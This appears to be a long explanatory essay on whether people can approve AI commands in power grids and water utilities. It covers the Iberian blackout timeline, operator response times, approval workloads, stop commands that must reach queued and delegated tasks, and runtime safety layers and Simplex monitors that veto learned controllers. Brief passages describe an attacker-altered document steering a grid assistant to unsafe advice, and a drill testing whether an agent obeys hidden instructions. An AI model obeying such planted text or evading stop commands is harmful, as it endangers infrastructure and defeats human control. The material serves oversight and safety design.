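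After 12:33:17, events moved too quickly for human approval. Red Eléctrica recorded plants in the third group tripping between 27 and 233 milliseconds apart. Even afterwards, the panel could not fully establish the order of events. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the panel's explanation that some recordings lacked accurate time stamps and the owners of some plants had no fault records. The European scale for classifying grid incidents counts high voltage as a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. According to the panel's text, as reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL* (2026), the voltage in Spain exceeded 110 per cent of its nominal value for 16 seconds before the blackout, which was too short to count as a violation on that scale.

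If the count starts at 12:22 instead, operators had ten minutes before the final climb in voltage, enough for a person to consider and accept a proposal. They used some of that time to request a gas-fired plant in Andalusia that could regulate voltage, but it needed an hour and a half to start and would not have been ready until 14:00. Faster approval would have saved a minute or two at best.

In those ten minutes, the operators had no live view of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and the amount generators were supplying, according to the panel's findings reported by pv magazine. They also couldn't see most rooftop solar systems, some of which were dropping off as the voltage rose. Displaying the reactive power gap requires only good measurements and subtraction, not AI. It might have given the operators a reason to reconnect reactors sooner, though this is easy to say in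 hindsight.

The panel recommended automatic control of the reactors. Its simulations indicated that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, and ENTSO-E (2026) describes the recommended solutions as technology that operators can already deploy. So the blackout is good evidence for automation in the last minute, but not for AI in particular.

### A separate example: falling frequency

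Grid emergencies more often start with a shortage of power than with high voltage, and a shortage allows a simple calculation of the time available. The large generators on a connected grid turn in step, which in Europe gives an alternating current of 50 cycles a second, or 50 hertz (Hz). If a power station drops out, demand does not change at first. The missing energy comes out of the rotation of the remaining machines, and they slow down:

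**rate of change of frequency = f₀ × lost power share ÷ (2 × H)**

The symbol f₀ stands for the normal frequency, 50 Hz. The lost power share is the lost generation divided by the power of the whole system, here 5 per cent, or 0.05. H is the inertia constant: the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the rotating machines could supply the whole system. With H at 4 seconds:

**50 × 0.05 ÷ (2 × 4) ≈ 0.31 Hz per second**

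The 2 is there because stored energy grows with the square of speed, so a machine that loses 2 per cent of its energy slows by only about 1 per cent. In the example, the stored energy could supply full power for four seconds. It is being drained at 5 per cent of full power, which removes 1.25 per cent of the store each second. The frequency therefore falls by about half that percentage each second, or 0.31 Hz.

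A drop of 1 Hz therefore takes about 3.2 seconds if nothing responds. Spain's first emergency step is to disconnect the pumps at pumped-storage hydro plants at 49.5 Hz, which this imaginary grid would reach in 1.6 seconds. Other customers are disconnected starting at 49 Hz. These times would halve at an inertia of 2 seconds, the level that ENTSO-E recommends according to Red Eléctrica (2025). With the inertia doubled to 8 seconds, the 1 Hz drop would take 6.4 seconds, which is still too short for a person to read an alarm and approve a response.

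The formula does not explain the Iberian collapse. Spain was connected to the rest of Europe until the last seconds, and its frequency fell because high voltage had already caused the generators to disconnect. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (UK Energy Research Centre, 2026) quotes the panel's conclusion that much higher inertia would not have kept Iberia synchronised with the rest of Europe.

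### Approving an action and approving a rule

When events happen too fast for a person to approve each action, grid operators have long relied on rules that people approve in advance and devices apply. An engineer may spend months studying whether pumps should disconnect at 49.5 Hz, but once that setting is approved, the relay disconnects them without waiting for a person.

| Action | Time scale | Can a person approve each action? |
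|---|---|---|
| Protective relays | Milliseconds | No. People approve the limits and time delays |
| Frequency response, in which generators or batteries adjust their output as frequency moves | Seconds | No. People approve how strongly each unit responds |
| Emergency load shedding, which disconnects customers in steps | Seconds | No. People approve the thresholds and the order of disconnection |
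| Switching shunt reactors | Minutes by hand, seconds if automatic | Only while voltage changes slowly |
| Redispatch, which changes the output of power stations or the flow between countries | Minutes to hours | Yes, though a market may choose the individual plants |
| Day-ahead planning, including which plants must run to support voltage | Hours | Yes |

People who approve a rule in advance have time to think, but they have to foresee the situation in which it will operate. Load shedding in Spain and Portugal worked as designed, but it was designed for a shortage of power, when disconnecting customers helps. On 28 April, generators were tripping because of high voltage, and disconnecting customers also unloaded the lines, which raised the voltage further. The panel wants defence plans that also react to fast changes in voltage.

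Load shedding can fail even in the kind of emergency it is meant for. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) describes an area that lost its last connections to the surrounding grid after an overloaded line disconnected. The gap between the area's generation and demand was so large that automatic load shedding could not hold the frequency, and the area collapsed at once.

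A setpoint that was right when a person approved it can also go out of date. To damp the first oscillation, Spanish operators set the direct-current link to send a constant 1,000 MW to France. The instruction had no condition that would end it, so about 25 minutes later, when Spain was severely short of power, the link was still exporting 1,000 MW. It continued until the final second of the collapse.

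Approval also covers only the written rule, so someone has to check that the settings in the equipment match it. The panel found many plants whose protection settings did not. A traffic signal with a faulty table of conflicting movements has the same weakness, because in both cases the safeguard uses the wrong values.

An AI that acted within seconds would also need approval in advance, which would be harder to give. A relay's rule can be a single threshold, such as 49.5 Hz, and an engineer can test the relay just above and below it. A neural network may combine hundreds of measurements, so nobody can list every situation in which it would disconnect a line. People could instead approve limits on which reactors it may switch, how many it may switch in a minute and within what voltage range, and leave the existing relays unchanged. Checking each command against these limits would then be a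 large part of the safety argument for a learned grid controller.

A third option falls between these two kinds of approval. At 12:22, an operator could have given an automatic scheme permission for the next half hour to reconnect reactors whenever the voltage passed a chosen level. The operator would then have judged the state of the grid shortly before the scheme had to act. This suits problems that build up over minutes and then escalate within seconds, but it would do little for a sudden fault with no warning signs.

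### AI in the control room

Grid operators use AI mostly to forecast and to sort information. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, from CIGRÉ, an international association of power engineers, draws on a survey of 109 participants in 26 countries, 58 of them system operators, in late 2022 and early 2023. The working group chose five uses to study in detail: forecasting renewable output, assessing whether the grid could ride out a disturbance, managing alarms and reports, inspecting equipment from images, and relieving overloaded lines. Only the last comes close to controlling the grid. GridOptions, the decision-support tool for transmission operators described earlier, falls into that last category.

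ERCOT manages about 90 per cent of Texas's electric load. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists two current uses, neither of which operates grid equipment. They are forecasting battery charge and the demand of large flexible customers, and detecting anomalies in market prices. For real-time operation, ERCOT sees AI mainly as a way to give operators recommendations so they can decide faster, although it also mentions automation that could improve real-time control. A 2024 white paper from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, also discusses AI in real-time operations as an aid to operators.

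ERCOT gives several reasons for caution about language models in particular: they were trained on little specialist data, lack safety guardrails and are poorly adapted to physical principles. Their outputs are also probabilistic, which limits their reliability in critical work. Some of these concerns may soon be out of date, since models have improved a great deal since August 2025. A broader concern is that experienced operators hesitate to follow a recommendation when they can't see how the model reached it.

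The blackout gives another reason to keep AI advisory. ENTSO-E calls it the first of its kind in Europe, so records of past European blackouts contained no overvoltage collapse for a model to learn from. Engineers could simulate one, but a simulator that used every plant's official protection settings would have shown some plants staying connected longer than they did. A model trained on it would have learned to rely on a margin that did not exist. CIGRÉ worries that people who oversee fewer decisions will understand less about how the AI's choices affect the grid. They would then be less able to take over when the model fails.

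But advice might have helped at 12:19. Operators had to damp an oscillation, and each remedy left less room to keep the voltage down. Which lines to switch in, how far to cut exports and which plants to turn down depended on the state of the whole grid, which a fixed protocol could not fully take into account. Software that compared several hundred combinations and showed the resulting voltages might have found a less harmful mix, with minutes left for a person to approve it. An ordinary simulation could do this too if it ran fast enough. The main advantage of AI models that approximate a slow simulation is speed, and an operator could check the chosen option with the slower program before acting.

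### The argument that people are running out of time

Supporters of letting AI act directly can point out that events on the grid are getting faster. Solar plants connect through inverters, electronic converters that can change the plants' output within seconds. According to Red Eléctrica, solar plants do this together when market prices change, which shifts power flows and voltages before other generators have adjusted. The panel found that some of these changes were as fast as switching equipment on or off.

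Large computing loads can also upset a grid's balance by disconnecting suddenly. On 22 July 2026 a routine disturbance on the transmission grid in northern Virginia led data centres to switch to their own generators. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) put the loss of load at 3 gigawatts (GW) within seconds. In November PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, reported a loss of nearly 3.9 GW, the largest of its kind in its history (PJM, 2026). When load disappears, the frequency formula works in reverse, and generators speed up because they have more power than they can deliver.

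In an earlier account from September, PJM (2026) described spikes in voltage and frequency that its operators and those of the local utility, Dominion, had to respond to quickly. The operators brought the situation under control, but no one could have approved or refused the transfer itself. Thousands of megawatts had moved under settings that the data centres' owners had chosen to protect their own computers.

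PJM responded on 16 November by asking the federal energy regulator to approve requirements that would keep large computing loads connected during such disturbances. NERC submitted a separate proposal the same month, according to Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*. If data centres stay connected through a brief dip in voltage, the emergency does not arise, so neither a person nor an AI has to respond to it within seconds.

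Faster equipment can also give operators more time. UKERC notes that Spain's renewable plants could have regulated voltage that day, but the rules did not require it, so their owners had not set them up to do it. An inverter that can cut its output in seconds can absorb reactive power just as quickly when the voltage rises. If the southern solar plants had done this, they would have counteracted each rise within seconds, and the operators might have regained their ten minutes. The case for direct AI control is stronger where no such local rule works because the right action depends on conditions across the whole grid, and where there is too little time for human approval.

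## A water utility's AI: operator response, approval workload and the stop command

Water in a main moves at about walking pace, so the effects of a fault at a treatment works may take half an hour to reach the first tap, and much longer to reach the rest if the water sits in a reservoir on the way. By comparison, the last stage of the Iberian blackout took seconds. Water therefore looks like the easiest kind of infrastructure in which to have a person approve every AI command. Whether that works depends on how much time is left when the operator learns of the fault, and on how many commands there are to approve.

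### What water utilities do with AI

An AI could choose many of the setpoints at a water treatment works. It could set the chlorine dose from the flow and quality of the incoming water, or set the dose of coagulant, a chemical that makes fine dirt clump together and settle. In the pipe network, it could schedule the pumps to fill reservoirs at night, when electricity is cheap, and let the reservoirs drain during the morning peak. Existing local controllers would still hold each setpoint.

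American utilities have recently described uses that are mostly further from the equipment. DC Water, which serves Washington, says nearly 70 per cent of its employees use AI tools (AWWA, *DC Water adds agents to its roster*, 2026). Its agents do repetitive office work, such as contacting everyone on a list and following up. A guest column in Water Online (January 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that collects quotes for 500 feet of iron pipe and drafts the purchase order. In the column, agents would also speed up the response to problems, but people would still exercise engineering judgement and do the field checks.

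*AI Is Already Entering The Water Sector*, a September 2026 article in Water Online, is similarly cautious. Its six water-sector authors see some truth in both the hopes for generative AI and the warnings about connecting it to critical infrastructure. They are preparing a guide for utilities.

*WEFTEC 2026* (Westerling, 2026), a report on the water industry's largest annual conference, describes a panel at which Angela Charles, director of Charlotte Water in North Carolina, spoke about employees' worries over AI. The utility responded with an AI framework that involved employees. In November, the Water Online guest column *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task* argued that the next test of this framework should be operational: when someone tells the AI to stop, the work already in its queue must stop too.

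### A dosing fault with 30 minutes available

In an invented example, an AI sets the chlorine dose at a treatment works. The sensor it relies on starts to read too low, so the AI raises the dose far above the safe level. The water flows at 1 metre a second and takes 30 minutes to reach the first customer, 1.8 kilometres away. A valve just before that customer's connection can hold the water back.

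| Step | Minutes taken | Minutes since the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Overdosed water reaches a second sensor downstream | 6 | 6 |
| The sensor takes a reading, and the alarm waits to rule out a momentary error | 4 | 10 |
| The operator notices the alarm | 2 | 12 |
| The operator works out which of the two sensors is wrong | 9 | 21 |
| The operator calls a manager and they decide to cut off the supply | 3 | 24 |
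| The valve closes, slowly, to avoid a pressure surge | 4 | 28 |

Detection and the valve use 14 of the original 30 minutes, so people have at most 16 to notice, diagnose and decide. The operator has two minutes to spare, so if a colleague spends ten minutes taking a sample by hand, the water reaches the customer first.

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), an August survey of advanced AI in critical infrastructure from the Australian research agency CSIRO, divides a response into similar steps. It argues that operators should judge a safeguard by the time from the start of a fault to its containment. Security research more often reports detector accuracy. The survey's list ends with a step that the table leaves out, confirming that the danger is contained. Sending someone to look at the valve could easily use up the last two minutes.

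Human approval would probably not have prevented this fault. The operator would have seen a proposal to raise the dose and a low chlorine reading that seemed to justify it. This is a common-cause failure, because the AI and the operator would have relied on the same broken sensor. A useful approval screen would also show the second sensor, though that sensor would still have read normal when the AI made the proposal.

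An interlock that stops the dosing pump when the second sensor reads high would act at minute 10, when 600 metres of pipe already contained overdosed water. A fixed cap on the pump's output would limit the dose from the first minute, even if nobody noticed a problem.

### How much an operator's response counts for

Akintoye and Harrow used a guideline of at least 20 to 30 minutes for an operator to respond to a safety alarm, and that guideline is hard to meet here. The alarm sounds at minute 10, leaving 20 minutes before the water arrives and 16 if the valve is to close in time. The time available to the operator is therefore at or just below the bottom of the range, even though the process looked slow at first.

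Having enough time doesn't make the operator certain to succeed. Process-safety analysts commonly assume that an operator with a clear alarm, a written procedure and enough time will still fail about once in ten. The calculation is simple:

**frequency of harm = frequency of the fault × probability that the operator fails**

If the dosing fault happens once a year, overdosed water reaches a customer about once in ten years. Adding a fixed cap that fails once in a hundred demands would reduce this to once in a thousand years, but only if the cap and the operator fail independently. Analysts should give no credit for an alarm that takes its reading from the sensor that caused the fault.

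Nuclear engineers in several countries follow a stricter rule. They design plants on the assumption that operators do nothing useful in the first 30 minutes after an accident, so automatic systems must control the plant without them until then. Under that rule, the water operator's response would not count as a safeguard, because the water would reach the customer before the 30 minutes were up.

A control-room simulator study gives some idea of how long operators take to respond. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) gave one participant seven faults to resolve on a simulated power grid. His first attempts without AI took between 289 and 605 seconds (the unit is an inference from the results), or about 5 to 10 minutes. He was already at the console waiting for a fault, so he noticed each one quickly.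 A water operator who is on the phone or dealing with another site would start later.

### When checking the advice takes longer than doing the job

The simulator study was mainly a test of ACAT, an early prototype in which a neural network helps recommend ways to resolve a fault. The participant worked over three partial days in a replica grid control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. He attempted every fault both with and without ACAT.

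He was slower with the AI in four of the seven cases. In those four, his average time rose from about 513 seconds to 754. In one of the other three, he solved the problem from memory, and the recorded time was zero. Over all seven cases the averages were close, and Wenskovitch and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on time. A significant effect was unlikely because the study tested a prototype with only one participant.

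The reasons for the delay are more useful than the averages. ACAT identified places on the grid by number, while operators know them by name, so the participant had to translate. A better interface could fix this fairly easily. ACAT also recommended cutting off customers too often, and he resolved every fault without doing so. He said that interpreting the recommendations took longer than implementing his own solution.

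In one case the advice did improve the result. With ACAT, the participant's solution disturbed the grid about half as much as his solution without it, on a score that counts switching and changes in generation. He also made more checks, which may be what careful review of good advice looks like. But he took 918 seconds, compared with 468 without ACAT. The operations manual in the experiment allowed 15 minutes (900 seconds) to correct a serious low voltage.

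In another case he was faster with ACAT, taking 148 seconds compared with 289 without it. He tested a solution on a copy of the grid, and it removed every violation of the operating limits. He then left out one step on the console representing the real grid, confident that a single action would be enough. Some violations remained, and they were worse than in his attempt without AI. Software that carried out exactly the plan he had tested would have avoided this mistake, which supports letting a machine execute what a person approves.

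Wenskovitch and colleagues observed someone who distrusted the advice and often ignored it. Operators can also make the opposite mistake of accepting bad advice, which researchers call automation bias. Thapa and colleagues treat this bias as well established and expect the persuasive output of newer models to make it worse. In their hypothetical example, a grid assistant draws on a document that an attacker has altered and recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. A tired operator accepts it because it appears to follow procedure. Their survey synthesises 226 sources and contains no experiment of its own. Forty of the sources concern who is in control, but that count doesn't measure how often operators miss errors.

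A utility could test how often its operators catch bad proposals by mixing deliberately bad ones into those they review and blocking them from reaching the equipment. Airport security services already do something similar when they insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners spot them. If operators accepted 30 of 100 bad proposals, the utility could not claim in its safety argument that approval stops nearly all errors.

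### Forty proposals an hour

In a second invented example, an AI sends one operator 40 proposals an hour, and a proper check takes 2 minutes.

**40 proposals × 2 minutes = 80 minutes of work per hour**

If the AI sends 40 proposals an hour and the operator can check 30, the backlog grows by 10 an hour. After three hours it reaches 30, and a new proposal waits an hour. By then the flow, reservoir levels and weather may have changed, so the operator would be approving a pump schedule based on hour-old conditions. To keep up, they would have to spend no more than 90 seconds on each proposal and do nothing else all shift.

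Operators could not keep reviewing forty proposals an hour for long, and they have other duties. Alarm-management guidance commonly treats about one alarm every ten minutes as manageable for one person in normal operation. Forty proposals an hour is nearly seven times that rate, and operators would still have the alarms to handle. Alarms are already enough of a concern in Britain that the water regulator Ofwat is funding a project to change how control rooms handle them, according to Water Online's *Ofwat-Funded Smart Alarm Project Hits Key Milestones*.

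Getting the total just under 60 minutes isn't enough either, because proposals arrive unevenly. If they come at random and each check takes exactly 2 minutes, queueing theory gives the average wait:

**average wait in minutes = busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)**

The busy share is the fraction of the hour that the operator spends checking proposals. With 20 proposals an hour, it is two-thirds, and a proposal waits 2 minutes on average before the operator looks at it. With 28 an hour, the busy share is 93 per cent and the average wait is 14 minutes, nearly all of the 16 minutes that people had in the dosing example. In practice the wait would often be longer, because a storm or a burst main would produce many proposals at once, when the operator has the most to do.

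A second operator would halve the load, but it would be cheaper to let small changes through automatically and have the operator approve only large ones. If 34 of the 40 proposals fall within approved limits, the remaining 6 take 12 minutes an hour, and the operator would have time to spend longer on each.

But small changes add up. Suppose the AI may raise the chlorine dose by up to 2 per cent without approval. If it makes the full 2 per cent increase 35 times in an hour, the dose doubles without any step needing approval. The limits therefore have to cover the total change over an hour or a day as well as the size of each step, and a fixed maximum dose should still apply.

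Commands could also be grouped, so that an operator approves one pumping plan for the night instead of dozens of separate starts and stops. That takes less time and makes it easier to see whether the reservoirs will be full by morning. But a single approval can then leave many commands waiting to run, so it matters a good deal what happens to them if the operator changes their mind.

### What a stop command has to reach

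The November column on stop commands, by the behavioural scientist Gleb Tsipursky, is a proposal, not a test result. Tsipursky (2026) makes the same case about telecommunications networks in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, with more detail on how to check it. Tsipursky points out that stopping the visible interface achieves little if a queued change, or a task the AI has passed to another program, can still run.

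To stop the AI, a water utility has to start by blocking new commands. The control network should withdraw the AI's access and reject anything more it sends. Telling the AI to stop is less reliable because it depends on a system the operator has just decided not to trust. Any agents to which the AI has delegated work must lose access at the same moment. Tsipursky wants these agents to work under the same limits as the agent that gave them the task, and credentials for maintenance work to expire at a set time.

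Pending commands are harder to find. They might include a change the operator has approved but the AI has not yet sent, a pump start planned for 2 a.m., and a message to a contractor. Some will be in the AI's queue, and others in the plant's scheduling software or a local controller's memory. Withdrawing the AI's access does not cancel a pump start already stored in the local controller.

Deleting every pending command could itself be dangerous. Suppose the AI is switching from pump A to pump B, and has stopped A but not yet started B. If the operator presses stop then and the system cancels everything, no pump is running and the pressure falls. A stop command should still reach every pending task, as the column's title requires, but engineers would have to mark in advance which tasks the system should cancel and which it should finish, or design the sequence so that B starts before A stops.

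Stopping the AI does not cancel commands it has already sent. A controller set to hold a high chlorine level will keep holding it after the AI is stopped, much as the direct-current link in the Iberian blackout kept exporting power on an old instruction. The operator therefore needs a list of recent changes and the value before each one. Restoring all the earlier values at once could also do damage, because abruptly closing valves or stopping pumps can cause a pressure surge that bursts a main. Water that has already been overdosed can only be held back or flushed out.

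The last part is the return to manual control, for which the operator has to know which controllers are running automatically, which sensors to trust and who is in charge. As the approval example shows, one person cannot take over from an AI that makes 40 adjustments an hour, so the plant has to switch to a simpler way of running. A fallback controller might hold fixed doses and keep the reservoirs fuller than the AI did. This works only if the reservoirs contain enough water when the AI stops. An AI that saves electricity by running them nearly empty every evening leaves the fallback controller less time than it would need.

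Tsipursky's drill tests the first two parts. An employee asks a test agent to make several simulated changes, including a notice to a supplier and an account update waiting in a queue, and withdraws permission halfway through. Someone then checks independently whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer work, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded it all. A green light on a dashboard doesn't count as evidence. A second test checks whether the agent obeys an instruction hidden in a document it has to summarise. If the agent fails, the operator repairs the system before giving it any more permissions.

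A water utility would have to extend this drill to physical equipment. It could use a spare pump and a valve on an isolated pipe, issue the stop while the valve is moving, and send someone to check where the valve ends up. The drill should also record how long it takes for a person to gain stable control of the plant, because the utility needs that figure to tell whether stopping the AI fits into the 16 minutes.

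### Why keep people approving, and how to keep them able

An operator often knows things that are missing from the AI's data. A crew may be repairing a main, the fire service may be about to open hydrants, or three customers on the same street may have phoned about a smell. Any of these could make an otherwise reasonable proposal wrong, and more sensors wouldn't detect them all.

Approval also makes a named person responsible for the decision, which is useful when that person has the time and information to refuse. If they have 90 seconds and the same faulty reading as the AI, their approval mostly determines who is blamed if the decision is wrong.

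The third argument is about skill. Water Online's *Who Will Replace Your Best Operator?* argues that a utility can fill a vacancy but cannot replace the judgement that kept the system stable at two in the morning. It recommends that utilities preserve that judgement while keeping the operator in command. Making decisions every shift should help operators keep their skill, although accepting a chlorine dose takes much less thought than working one out. The simulator study lasted only a few days, so it could not show whether months of accepting recommendations would have made the participant worse at finding his own solutions.

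A utility could ask operators to enter their own figure for a few decisions each shift before they see the AI's. Three decisions at five minutes each would take 15 minutes. Operators would get practice, and the utility would learn how often operators and the AI disagree.

Thapa and colleagues doubt that a formal right to intervene protects anyone by itself. They distinguish between nominal and effective control, because an operator with the authority to override an AI may be unable to do it in time or may not know what to do afterwards. They write that human control must be "explicitly designed, exercised, and maintained". For dangerous or irreversible actions, they recommend limiting the AI's authority by default and keeping a way back to human operation. They also want explanations that help an operator choose what to do by showing how uncertain a recommendation is, where its information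 came from, which limits it would break and what fallback is available.

One recommendation for infrastructure operators is to practise running the service with part of the system out of action. If a utility has ten operators and holds a takeover drill every three months with one operator at the controls, each operator gets a turn every two and a half years. Monthly drills would shorten that to ten months, which is still a long gap for someone who may have to take over the plant alone at night.

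## A learned grid controller with a safety layer that can veto it

Software might be able to check forty proposals an hour even if an operator can't. It can simulate each command before it reaches the equipment and block any that would cause an overload. Malik tested this idea on simulated power grids in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (April 2026).

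*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Load Shedding of Power Systems* (Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2020) trained a controller to disconnect customers after a fault so that the voltage recovers. *Barrier Function-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems* (2021) used a training score that falls towards minus infinity as the grid nears a safety limit. Both papers tested their controllers on the same small standard grid model. Such a score discourages dangerous commands but, like the learned penalties for traffic signals, cannot block one after training.

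Few such systems reached a control room. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021) found in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* that power companies had never adopted most of the AI techniques researchers proposed. One reason was a lack of realistic data on emergencies, which are rare. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which published the report, was developing a learned emergency controller called HADREC. Malik's approach leaves the AI untrusted and puts the safety limits in a separate layer.

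### What the controller decides

Malik used Grid2Op, a research simulator in which a controller runs a transmission grid in steps of about five minutes. At each step the controller receives the loading of every line, the output of the generators, the demand, and a map of which lines are connected. Loading is the flow on a line divided by its limit, so a line at 1.0 is at its limit.

According to the paper's appendix, the AI can only do nothing or disconnect one line, though the main text also lists reconnecting lines and changing the output of generators. Electricity spreads over every available path, so disconnecting one line can draw power away from an overloaded line elsewhere, but it can also overload neighbouring lines.

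Malik trained the AI by reinforcement learning on a small grid, rewarding it for keeping the grid running and penalizing it for overloads and collapse. The design is hierarchical, in that a learned upper level chooses the general action and a fixed lower level checks it and carries it out.

### How the safety layer replaces an action

Before a command takes effect, the safety layer applies it to a simulated copy of the grid and calculates the loading one step ahead:

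**allow the action only if the highest predicted loading ≤ the limit**

Suppose line A has a loading of 0.95 and the AI proposes to disconnect line B. If A's loading rises to 1.12 in the simulation, the safety layer blocks the command. The loading limit is 1.0 in Malik's main text and 0.98 in the appendix.

The paper's main text and appendix also differ on what happens next. In the main text, the layer searches a short list of corrective actions for a safe one that changes the AI's proposal as little as possible, while in the appendix it does nothing.

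Vetoing an action can leave the grid in more danger than allowing it. Suppose a storm takes out a line and pushes its neighbour to 1.2 times its limit. The AI proposes an action that would bring the neighbour down to 1.05, but the safety layer blocks it because the line would still be over the limit. By default, the simulator disconnects a line after two steps above its limit, or at once if the overload is extreme, according to Grid2Op's *Parameters*. The power then moves to other lines, which may overload in turn. A better rule for emergencies would compare the proposed action with doing nothing and choose the safer one.

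### Survival and vetoes

Malik's stress test used a grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. Each of the 20 runs began with a forced line outage and lasted up to 200 steps, or nearly 17 hours of grid time. A second test ran the controllers, without retraining, on a grid that has 36 substations and 59 lines according to Grid2Op's *Available environments*.

| Test | Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Average vetoes per run |
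|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, line forced out | Single-level AI | 50.35 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Small grid, line forced out | Single-level AI with safety layer | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Small grid, line forced out | Two-level AI with safety layer | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large grid | Single-level AI | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Large grid | Safety layer with a simple or random controller | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Large grid | Two-level AI | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
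| Large grid | Two-level AI with safety layer | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

On the small grid, adding the safety layer tripled the single-level AI's survival. But peak loading averaged 1.14, and an average above 1 shows that some runs broke the limit with the layer switched on. That is hard to reconcile with Malik's description of safety as a "runtime invariant", a condition that holds at every moment. The forced outage may have overloaded a line before the layer had any action to veto, or the replacement action may have failed to relieve the overload.

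The two-level AI survived all 20 runs with very little help from the safety layer. The layer averaged a quarter of a veto per run, or one changed action every 800 steps, which is nearly three days of grid time. Malik reports no stress test of the two-level AI without the layer, so it may have survived just as well alone. Twenty runs is also a small sample. A controller that fails in one run out of ten would survive all 20 about 12 per cent of the time.

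All four controllers lasted the full 200 steps on the large grid, so it was too easy a test to separate them by survival. The safety layer lowered the two-level AI's peak loading from 0.98 to 0.87, but the single-level AI peaked at 0.88 without the layer. At least on this grid, these figures do not support Malik's conclusion that single-level reinforcement learning is insufficient for grid control. The layer intervened about once every 80 minutes, which suggests that the AI's choices suited the new grid less well.

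A controller that never acts would have been a useful comparison. Grid2Op's *Model Based / Planning methods* describes doing nothing while the grid is safe as a successful technique. If an idle controller also lasted 200 steps on the large grid, lasting that long would be little evidence that any of the four controllers helped. Malik also does not explain how a neural network built for 20 lines can take readings from 59 lines.

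### What the simulation leaves out

In these tests, the safety layer made its predictions with the simulator's own model of the grid. A model of a real grid would not match the equipment exactly. Malik acknowledges that real use would need fast, reliable approximations of the grid, but the experiment did not test the layer with an imperfect model.

Grid2Op is designed for decisions a person could make today, about once a minute, and leaves out most fast automatic control. Voltage is not its main focus, and its developers say nobody has tested it in production. With five-minute steps, the entire final voltage climb and collapse in Iberia would fit between two of the AI's decisions.

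### The Simplex architecture and its variants

Malik's design is related to the Simplex architecture, which engineers first developed to test new controllers safely on dangerous equipment. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes the architecture's three parts. A high-performance controller that nobody has shown to be safe runs the equipment most of the time. A run-time monitor determines when a trusted fallback controller takes over.

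Nesti and colleagues ran an AI and its monitor on one chip but in isolated partitions, so that an attack on the AI's software could not reach the monitor. The monitor can also handle late commands. Neural networks often run on software designed to be fast on average, so some commands may miss their deadlines, and even a good command may be useless by then.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, used on F-16 fighters, is one of the best-known systems of this kind. It contains no machine learning, and the untrusted controller it overrides is a human pilot. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a May 2016 incident in which a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before the system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000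 feet above the ground. By 2023 the system had saved 13 pilots, according to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023).

Rolling level and pulling up will recover the aircraft from almost any dive that starts high enough, but a power grid has no single fallback like that. The right response to an overload depends on which line is overloaded, which generators can still change their output, and what has already failed.

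Simplex takes control away from the AI completely until the danger has passed. A shield, such as Malik's safety layer, blocks individual actions and leaves the AI in control. Shields suit discrete choices such as "disconnect line 7", and the action mask for traffic signals is a simple example of a shield. A barrier-function filter suits commands on a continuous scale. If the AI commands 60 megawatts and only 52 are safe, the filter sends 52.

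Engineers can also blend the AI's command with the fallback's, giving the fallback more weight as the system gets closer to danger. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, warn that the two commands can cancel out. If one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, averaging their commands sends the vehicle straight into it.

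### The barrier condition

A barrier function turns the state of the equipment into a single number, h. It is positive or zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For a power line with a limit of 90°C, h could be 90 minus the temperature. In its simplest form, the condition on every command is:

**rate of change of h ≥ −α × h**

The constant α (alpha) sets how quickly the controller may use up the margin. If α is 0.1 per minute, then at 70°C, where the margin h is 20 degrees, the line may warm by at most 2 degrees a minute. At 85°C it may warm by only half a degree a minute, and at 90°C not at all. If the AI's command would warm an 85°C line by 1.5 degrees a minute, the filter searches for the smallest change to the command that limits the warming to half a degree a minute.

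The guarantee depends on such a command existing. If a neighbouring line fails while this one is at 89°C, the controller may be unable to stop the warming in time. Engineers therefore have to choose h so that a permitted command exists in every state from which they claim safety. For a large grid, this is much harder than writing down the temperature limit.

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitor that uses a barrier to decide when to switch controllers. In the simulated microgrid (a small local power network), a neural network set the voltage of a solar installation. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the monitor predicted the barrier's value, h, one step ahead for the neural network's proposed command, then subtracted the largest possible prediction error. If the result was zero or less, a conventional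 controller took over. The monitor also switched if the state could leave the model's range within one step.

The test of the switch used a deliberately bad controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the monitor intervened on average about three steps, or 9 milliseconds, before the voltage would have passed its limit. The trained neural network never triggered a switch in the comparison runs. In the simplest set-up, it brought the voltage to its target in 67.5 milliseconds on average, against 102.3 for the conventional controller.

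### When control has to switch

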